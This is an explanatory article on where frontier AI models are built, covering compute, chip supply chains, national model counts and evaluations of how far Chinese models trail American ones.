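# The geopolitics of foundation models: where frontier AI is built and how national competition shapes it

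## What it takes to build a frontier model, and how to assign one to a country

Foundation models are large artificial intelligence models, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Coding assistants, many image generators, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable ones, and both governments treat the ability to build them as a matter of national power. The geopolitics of foundation models concerns where the models come from, which countries control their inputs, and how rivalry between states affects the companies that build them. Much of the interest in the subject comes from a worry about safety, because a developer that fears losing to a foreign competitor may test less and release sooner.

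### Foundation models and frontier models

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Bommasani and colleagues considered several names and rejected "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that such a model is incomplete by itself. Developers adapt it to make many task-specific models. A later survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), lists three features that separate foundation models from their predecessors: they train on broad data, often gathered from across the web; they learn by self-supervision, predicting missing parts of raw data so that nobody has to label it by hand; and they can be adapted to many uses.

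It is hard to say how broad the data must be. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) offers a rough test that counts data as broad if it bears on many economically or strategically useful tasks. A large web crawl meets this test, unlike a set of weather records. The paper concedes that the idea may be too vague for a legal definition.

A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest of any model at a given time, so models drop out of the category as better ones appear. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

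Some counts define the frontier by the size of the training run instead, but they use different cutoffs. Epoch AI's guide to its model database fields defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute when they were released, which gives 138 of 3,731 models. The overview in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the top ten. The economist Piyush Akimitsu, who also works from Epoch's data, counts 164 "frontier models" for 2025 alone, so he must be using a wider set. The "notable" category is wider still. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify as notable through more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a high training cost or a best result on a recognised benchmark, so it may be nowhere near the frontier. Two tallies of "leading models" by country can therefore differ without either being wrong.

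### From data to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers and data workers first collect text, images and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from.

The next stage is pre-training. The model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. The model predicts part of the data, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not yet reliably behave in useful ways.

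In post-training, developers shape how the base model behaves by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This stage takes less compute than pre-training but a great deal of human labour. Developers can save some of the expense through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

The developer then builds the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. At release, a developer can let anyone download the weights, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them and sell access over the internet. Running the trained model, which is called inference, takes additional computing power for every answer. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, need much more of it. Since January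 2025, a growing share of the gains in capability has come from post-training and from extra compute during inference. A shortage of chips therefore limits a country's developers both when they train models and when they serve customers.

"Compute" is the usual word for this computing power. For a training run it means the total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. Meta's Llama 2-70B, a model from 2023 with unusually full documentation, shows how Epoch AI arrives at such a number. Meta used 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 1,728 hours, or 72 days. Multiplying the chip-hours by each chip's rated speed (about 312 trillion operations a second) and by the 40% of that speed which the chips achieve in practice gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The other method needs no knowledge of the hardware. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model, such as a weight)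 and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data:

6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The results differ by about 9%, which is good agreement for this kind of estimate. Epoch estimates that the run's compute cost about $1.1 million and that the run drew 0.8 megawatts of power.

Frontier training runs are far larger. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 25 times as much as Llama 2-70B, and that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems, so outsiders have to estimate.

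AI chips vary in speed, so a stock of them is measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated performance. According to Stanford HAI, the world had 17.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

### The inputs and why they are scarce

Governments fight over chips more than any other input. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026.

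Electricity is scarce because grids grow slowly. In the United States, a typical new generator waits about five years for a connection, up from less than two years in 2008, according to an earlier study of connection queues cited by Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. New transmission lines can take four to eight years to build.

Few companies can raise the money to build a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that stays at the frontier pays for much more than one training run. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

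Few researchers have experience with frontier training runs, and they have become harder to recruit from abroad. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017.

Data is scarce because model-generated text has not replaced real data in pre-training, but developers can get more out of existing data by selecting it carefully. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks because its developers pruned and curated its data, even though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters.

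The main constraint on building frontier models varies by country. China has ample energy but too few AI chips, while the United States is least competitive on energy, according to an expert quoted in TIME.

### The chip supply chain

AI chips cross several borders before they reach a data centre. American companies design most of the leading chips. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

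The designs go to Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92%. That figure comes from a 2021 report, and TSMC has since started operating in the United States also, so it is only a rough guide to the current share.

Factories print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside it, to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American, supply the entire HBM market. TSMC also does about 90% of advanced packaging, the final step, which combines the processor and memory in a single package.

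Akimitsu compares the steps using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration from competition law. The index is the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage market share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Cloud computing, where developers rent their chips, scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100, and the ultraviolet machines 10,000. The exact values depend partly on market-research estimates that change from quarter to quarter, but no plausible revision would change the order.

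Although China is weak in most of these steps, it is strong in the minerals they depend on. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium sales to the United States in 2024.

Dominance of this kind threatens supply more than price. If a metal accounts for a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in the metal's price raises the chip's cost by only 0.01%, but a manufacturer that cannot get the metal cannot make the chip. This is why governments that control a chokepoint in the supply chain use export licences, and why a company with plenty of money may still be unable to get what it needs.

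### Four meanings of "built in"

Saying that a model was "built in" a country can mean that the developer is headquartered there, its staff work there, the data centre is there, or the owner of the chips is based there. For many models, all four criteria give the same country. When they differ, the country assigned to the model depends on which criterion is used.

Most counts assign a model to its developer's country. Epoch AI records the country or countries associated with the developing organisation. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2017* (2025), which draws on Epoch's data, uses the location of the primary organisation with which a system's authors are affiliated. This method follows the employer's location rather than the researcher's, so a researcher in Zurich who works for a Californian company counts towards the United States.

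How Google DeepMind's models are assigned affects which countries count as having built frontier AI. The laboratory has its headquarters in London and belongs to Google, in California. In a table of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI listed its Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, had an ECI score of 153.99, above the 152.03 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Yet the headline finding above that table was that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been developed in the United States, which is true only if a model listed under both countries counts as American. In a later table, with models up to June 2026, Epoch AI lists the same Gemini models under the United States alone. That label is correct by ownership but doesn't reflect where many of the staff work.

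Chip counts bring in the other two meanings, where the chips are located and who owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives similar figures for the two. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States, regardless of who owns it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total as of the end of 2025, including any located abroad.

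Many developers train on chips rented from specialised providers, so a developer, its chips' owner and the data centre can each be in a different country. Suppose a company headquartered in Beijing rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre from an American cloud provider. The model it trains is Chinese in any count of models, but the chips count as Malaysian by location and American by owner. China's share of the world's AI compute, about 10% by location, would then understate what Chinese developers can use, by an amount that depends on how much they rent abroad.

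The right way to assign a model to a country depends on the question. The developer's headquarters matter most for questions about its conduct, because the managers who decide when to release a model answer first to their home government. The data centre's location determines which grid powers it and which state could shut it down, while ownership determines who can refuse a customer.

### Turning points

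- October 2022: The US Department of Commerce introduces the first broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips, and of the machines for making them, to China.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. At that time leading systems could not reliably pass professional examinations in law or medicine. By early 2026 they could, and almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

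- January 2025: DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's total, and gives it an ECI score of 139, against 126 for the original GPT-4. Nearly two years of progress in training methods separate the two models, so the comparison flatters DeepSeek somewhat. It still showed that a Chinese developer could go well past GPT-4 on much less compute.

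- July 2026: Moonshot, another Chinese company, releases Kimi K3. It had already brought out three open-weight Kimi models that year, and the one from April, Kimi K2.6, scored 151 in the table that Epoch AI compiled, about level with the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

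## Which countries build the leading models

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models, but it is less clear which of them builds more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Akimitsu finds 79 Chinese models and 68 American ones out of 164 that year. Both took their data from Epoch AI.

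### Why the counts disagree

Most of the difference probably comes from the rule for which models to count. Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's "notable" category. Epoch AI considers a model's citations, users and benchmark results, but a model can also qualify on training cost alone. To do so, it must cost more than $1 million or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. This threshold rises as frontier training gets more expensive. It would be $3 million if the most expensive run so far had cost $300 million. Epoch's staff can also add models at their discretion. The category included 95 models for 2025.

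Akimitsu's 164 "frontier models" are too many for Epoch AI's definition of the term, under which a new model would have had to enter the top ten by training compute about every two days. The "large-scale" category in Epoch AI's *AI Models* fits much better. It covers every model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and because that threshold is fixed, more developers can afford to cross it each year. Akimitsu's totals grew roughly as expected under that definition, from 30 models in 2022 to 121 in 2023 and 168 in 2024. However, the match is inferred from the number of models, and he may have used another rule.

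The large-scale threshold is low by current standards. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* puts the cost of reaching it at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Llama 2-70B, from 2023, used about eight times the threshold, and Grok 4 about 5,000 times. A company can release several models a year above the threshold without coming near the frontier. If Akimitsu did use this threshold, his figures mean that Chinese developers released more large models than American developers did in 2025, though the American models may still have been better.

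A compute threshold also favours developers who publish the details that outsiders need for an estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, developers of proprietary models typically don't disclose their data and hardware, and Our World in Data warns that the count may miss some of these models. American frontier companies mostly keep their models proprietary, while many Chinese developers release weights that anyone can inspect. The count therefore probably misses more American models than Chinese ones, though it is hard to tell how many.

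Late additions to the database change the totals too. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 40 American and 15 Chinese notable models for 2024. The 2026 edition reports that releases fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025, even though the 2025 totals of 50 and 30 are higher than those earlier figures. If so, China's 2024 total must have risen from 15 to more than 30 after the 2025 edition came out, through late additions, changed criteria or both. Epoch AI says its less prominent entries can arrive months after a model's release. China's 2025 figure may well rise in the same way, so one edition's count should not be compared with another's.

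In Epoch AI's cumulative count, which runs to about September 2025, the United States developed over half of all known large-scale models and China a quarter. The European Union developed 45 and the United Kingdom 42. Because the count includes years when few Chinese developers worked at that scale, China could lead in 2025 alone and still be far behind in the total.

| Count | What it includes | United States | China |
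|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2025 | Notable models | 50 | 30 |
| Akimitsu, 2025 | A wider set, probably models above 10²³ FLOP | 68 | 79 |
| Epoch AI, all years to about September 2025 | Models above 10²³ FLOP | Over half | A quarter |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, 2023 to December 2025 | Models that led the index | All, if Google DeepMind counts as American | None |

Sources also differ in how they count models built by international teams, though this matters less. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where an author's institution is based, so one model can count more than once. The writer Dror Poleg, who also uses Epoch AI's notable models, divides each such model equally among its countries. He adds up training compute instead of models, so larger training runs count for more. As of August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of that compute.

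### Concentrated by country, dispersed by developer

Akimitsu also applies the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to countries, squaring and adding up their percentage shares of the models. China's share of his 2025 models is 48% and the American share 41%:

48² + 41² = 2,304 + 1,681 = 3,985

The other countries' 11% would add 121 points if a single country held all of it, and almost nothing if many countries had one model each, so the index for 2025 is about 4,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index shows that 2.5 countries with equal shares would produce the same score.

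Akimitsu reports that the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to a fall from 3.4 equal-sized countries to 1.8. He calls the 2026 value provisional because it covers only 23 models, up to July. If each model belongs to one country, the index equals 5,539 only when the leading country has 16 models, the next has 6 and a third has 1. Moving a single model from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 5,200. The drop from 164 models in 2025 to 23 in the first seven months of 2026 is too steep to reflect what developers released, and slow data entry probably explains much of it. The full-year figure of about 4,000 is a safer end point and still shows a clear rise since 2023.

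The index would be the same if China and the United States swapped shares, so it can't show which of them leads. This makes it useful for comparing the two counts, which put different countries first but agree closely on the two countries' combined share of the field. Stanford HAI's figures for 2025, which put the United States ahead, give an index of about 3,800.

The field is much less concentrated by developer than by country. Akimitsu gives a concentration index of about 490 for developers in 2025, equivalent to some 20 developers of equal size and far below the 1,800 mark for a highly concentrated market. Stanford HAI's smaller set is less evenly spread. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, and the full list of leading developers gives an index of roughly 900, which is still low.

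AI companies have far more competitors than their governments do. If one developer stopped work, others could serve most of its customers. A rule that either Washington or Beijing imposed on its own developers would cover close to half of the models in Akimitsu's count, and the two governments together could reach almost 90% of them. An agreement on how to develop AI would need many companies to sign it, but only those two governments.

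The developer index overstates the competition at the very top because it gives a small, cheap model the same weight as a flagship. Its figure of "20 equal developers" describes the field as a whole and is a poor guide to how many companies could build the world's best model.

### The developers in late 2026

The US developers at or near the frontier are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Mehran Gul wrote in Fortune in November 2026 that the frontier is largely a contest among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

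OpenAI released its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, together with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday coding and writing, according to the Turkish technology site Webtekno in *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. On a test of whether a project's managers would accept a model's changes to real code, Sol scored within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI also has a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, GPT-6 Cyber. CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that the company released it on 5 November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers.

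Anthropic followed four days later with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its *Announcements* describes as its most capable models for demanding technical work. Both use the same underlying model, according to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Fable is generally available but blocks most cybersecurity tasks. Selected organisations have access to Mythos and can use it for those tasks.

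Product ranges like these make it harder to say what counts as one model. A database could count Fable and Mythos as one model or two. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Cyber between 22 September and 5 November, and it includes the first four in its list of releases. A country's total can therefore rise because one of its companies sells more versions of a model, even if its developers can't build anything more advanced than before.

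Google is the third American company competing to build frontier models. It had 12 notable models in 2025, while xAI had 5 and Meta had 3.

China's list of developers is longer. Alibaba led with 11 notable models in 2025, followed by DeepSeek with 4, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai with 3 each. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities in October 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also makes Seedance, one of the strongest video generators. Xiaomi entered the field in 2025 with its MiMo models.

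Few developers outside these two countries come close. Europe's main developer is Mistral, in France. South Korea's LG AI Research had 4 notable models in 2025, as many as DeepSeek.

### How much a broad field is worth

Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the usual comparison of the best American model with the best Chinese one misses a Chinese strength, because dozens of companies in China can build competitive models, compared with a handful in the United States. Besides the companies above, he names Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax.

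He thinks this helps China in several ways. China could stay in contention even if one or two of its companies failed badly. Strong models can also come from companies that foreign observers aren't watching. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and few people had heard of it before its release in early 2025 wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Meituan, which released its LongCat 2.0 model in June 2026, is a food-delivery company. Different companies can also lead in different abilities, as ByteDance did in video, so no single Chinese company has to beat OpenAI at everything.

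In data that run to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model to set a record on its index since 2023 was American, and Gul's own description of the frontier in late 2026 names only American companies. Even ten developers don't put a country in the lead if each is a few months behind. Having so many may even slow China's best developers, since it divides the country's limited stock of chips among more training runs. Open-weight releases offset some of this waste, because each developer can study and build on what its rivals have published.

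Stanford HAI's counts by developer also suggest that the two industries differ less than Gul's account implies. OpenAI produced 38% of the notable American models in 2025, and Alibaba produced 37% of the Chinese ones. The top three American developers (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) had 38 models, about three-quarters of their country's total. The top three in China (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tsinghua University) had at most 19, or just under two-thirds. China's field is only moderately broader by this measure. The count may understate the difference because it leaves out competent models that aren't notable, and many capable developers behind the leaders would mostly produce models of that kind.

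Gul and his critics are partly answering different questions. The record-setting developers, so far a few American companies, are a guide to where a dangerous new ability will first appear. The number of developers who can reach a given level matters more for what happens afterwards. When many can, persuading one of them to hold back achieves little, because another will get there soon. This is already more true of China than of the United States. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all decided to slow down, the frontier would advance more slowly, at least until a Chinese developer caught up.

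## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most evaluators who measured the gap in time found that Chinese developers took roughly four to eight months to match American releases in 2026. Other sources put the gap at about 3%. In October the press called the gap the smallest on record, but by late November the press was reporting that Chinese models might fall further behind. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in units and choice of tests.

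### Months and percentages

A capability lag is the number of months it takes one country's models to reach a level of measured ability that another country's models have already reached. Another way to measure the gap is to compare the two countries' scores on the same test at the same time. Because a test score can't go above 100%, the gap in scores can shrink even while the lag in months grows.

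The gap in test scores between American and Chinese models can shrink even as the Chinese models fall further behind. On a hypothetical test, the best American model's odds of solving a task double every two months. At the start, it solves eight tasks for each one it fails, a score of 89%. The best Chinese model is six months behind, or three doublings, so its odds are 1 to 1 and it scores 50%. A year later, the American odds have doubled six more times, to 512 to 1. If the Chinese lag has grown to eight months, or four doublings, the Chinese odds are 32 to 1. The scores are then 99.8% and 97.0%, so the gap has shrunk from 39 percentage points to less than 3.

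A percentage can also mislead when the scale has no natural zero, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In Epoch AI's table for 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.28, about 6% below the 153.99 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, was only 18% below Gemini 3 Pro, so the 6% gap amounts to almost a third of the progress that American developers made in 32 months.

A lag measured in months is easier to interpret, but it only shows how long ago American developers had models as capable as today's best Chinese ones. Chinese developers may need more or less time than that to match today's best American model. The lag also depends on release dates, so a company that holds back a finished model makes its country look less advanced than it is.

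### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The best-documented measurement of the lag comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released that month, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested at the time.

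CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved, except in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
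| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| All | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

Two of these tests are not public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, CAISI used a version that only a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 difficult hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated its score on the rest.

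To combine the results, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has a capability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ has a 50% chance of success. In general, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). The ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on their capabilities, because δ cancels out. A single number can therefore describe the gap between two models on both easy and hard tasks. CAISI estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain.

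CAISI then put the capabilities on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points:

460 / 200 = 2.3, and 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore about 12 times V4 Pro's. In a July report, CAISI said that every 400 points on the scale multiplies the odds by 10, which would make the factor about 14. The difference is due to rounding.

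A factor of 12 in the odds raises the success rate by an amount that depends on the task, rather than making success 12 times as likely. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro's success rate is 10%, GPT-5.5's would be 58%, and if V4 Pro's is 99%, the two models would be less than one percentage point apart. The factor applies to single tasks, not benchmark totals. On ARC-AGI-2 as a whole, the odds differ by a factor of only 4.4, partly because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty.

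The lag in months is the time between V4 Pro's release and that of the earlier American model closest to its level. That model was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. Statistical error hardly affects this result. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the margin equals about two weeks of progress.

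### Why DeepSeek found a lag of two months

DeepSeek's own technical report puts V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of tests, and probably not from a faulty set-up, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond. V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics and is about level with it in science, but trails by 14 to 17 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

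If CAISI's weights apply to these nine tests alone, the three on which V4 Pro does worst make up half of its overall score, while the three mathematics tests make up a fifth. CAISI's method also assumes that one capability number can describe a model. Opus 4.6 has the higher number, so it should do better than V4 Pro on all nine tests, but on four it doesn't. The eight-month figure is an average over domains where the lag is much shorter or longer, and in mathematics V4 Pro was close to the frontier.

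CAISI had found a similar pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested in November 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, the model scored 89.3% against GPT-5's 89.8%, and it beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. On Cybench, another set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5%. CAISI didn't say how many months behind the model was, but Kimi K2 Thinking also scored below Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old by then, on the cyber and software tests.

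Chinese models may do better on well-known tests because the questions, or close copies, end up in their training data. Developers may also tune their models to the tests that buyers look at. But the gap is just as wide on CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as public in its July report, so leaked questions can't be the whole explanation. Hacking and rewriting programs both take many steps, and Chinese models seem weaker at long tasks than at answering questions.

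### Other measurements in months

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model's overall capabilities near those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities near those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. These results imply a lag of about six months overall and four months in cyber. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

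The drop from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up. On seven of the eight benchmarks that CAISI reports for both models, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro, and it scored slightly lower on PortBench. Its only clear advantage was on the hacking challenges, at 39% against an estimated 32%. The July tests also left out ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro had one of its worst results, so the change in tests could account for some of the two-month drop.

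The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) independently tested GLM-5.2 and found it similar to Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. On longer simulated attacks, the model was only about as good as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The institute therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models.

Epoch AI has the longest series of measurements of the gap. On its general index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight index points since January. This comparison leaves out closed Chinese models and could include open American ones, but it gives a fair idea of the Chinese lag because Chinese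 companies released most of the strongest open-weight models that year.

Estimates of the lag are sensitive to small differences in score. Kimi K2.6 came out eight months after GPT-5 and scored one point higher on Epoch AI's index, which suggests a lag of eight months. But if Kimi K2.6 was really better than GPT-5, the lag was only five months, because American models stayed at about GPT-5's level until Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scored four points above GPT-5. A one-point difference is too small to show which estimate is right, since Epoch AI's margins of error are usually at least two points in each direction.

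Epoch AI's latest estimate, from October 2026, covers only cyber capabilities. It puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was also well behind the leading American models.

### Objections to CAISI's results

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which introduced the export controls on AI chips and so has an interest in whether China appears to be falling behind. The article adds that the index from Artificial Analysis, a private benchmarking company, shows a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one.

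CAISI's figures nevertheless agree fairly well with those of evaluators outside the US government. Its estimate that V4 Pro trails by eight months is close to Epoch's average of seven. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to match Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities, which is at the favourable end of the British range. It also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so the decision to use it suggests that CAISI was not trying to make Chinese models look bad.

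The disagreement over the trend is also smaller than it looks. CAISI writes that the American lead is roughly eight months and doesn't claim that it is growing. If American progress speeds up, a steady lag in months produces a wider gap in scores, so the lines on a chart of scores can move apart even though China is no further behind in time.

Outsiders can't check private tests, although keeping the tests private stops developers from training on the answers. In the V4 Pro evaluation, PortBench is the only test for which readers have to rely on CAISI alone, and it has about a tenth of the weight. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which would rule out picking the tests that made V4 Pro look worst. It could still have chosen kinds of task on which it expected Chinese models to struggle.

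American models also had an advantage in the July cyber tests. CAISI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to them, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers can't switch these filters off, so the gap in the hacking help they can get is smaller than the gap in capability.

CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding those that did much worse on public benchmarks or cost much more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The comparison is useful to a buyer who has already decided that a model of this level is good enough. But it leaves out the expensive American flagships, so it can't show how much a customer would save by switching from one of them to V4 Pro.

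Other comparisons find much larger savings. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of its report, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CAISI measured the cost of finishing tasks that both models solved, and a low price per token saves less if the model needs more tokens to finish.

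The estimate of eight months does not use the price comparison. The comparison is also some evidence against the charge of bias. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, found the company's models behind American ones on both cost and performance, but CAISI later reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper.

### The 3% gap

Comparisons of benchmark scores give the smallest estimates of the gap. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2026 puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, found a similar gap in October on LiveBench, which tests models on questions, puzzles and other tasks. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, just under 3% below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model.

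The gap on this measure shrank quickly. Bloomberg Intelligence had earlier put it at an average of 10–15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, later reported that the 3% gap was the lowest on record.

Chinese models improved over those months, but the 3% figure exaggerates how close they came. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench, with five other models in the top 2.3 points. A test that separates the leaders so little is a poor measure of the distance between them. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. June allows a more direct comparison, because the analysts linked that month's narrowing to GLM-5.2. Chinese models were then 6% behind on LiveBench, which is compatible with CAISI's estimate that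 GLM-5.2 was about six months behind.

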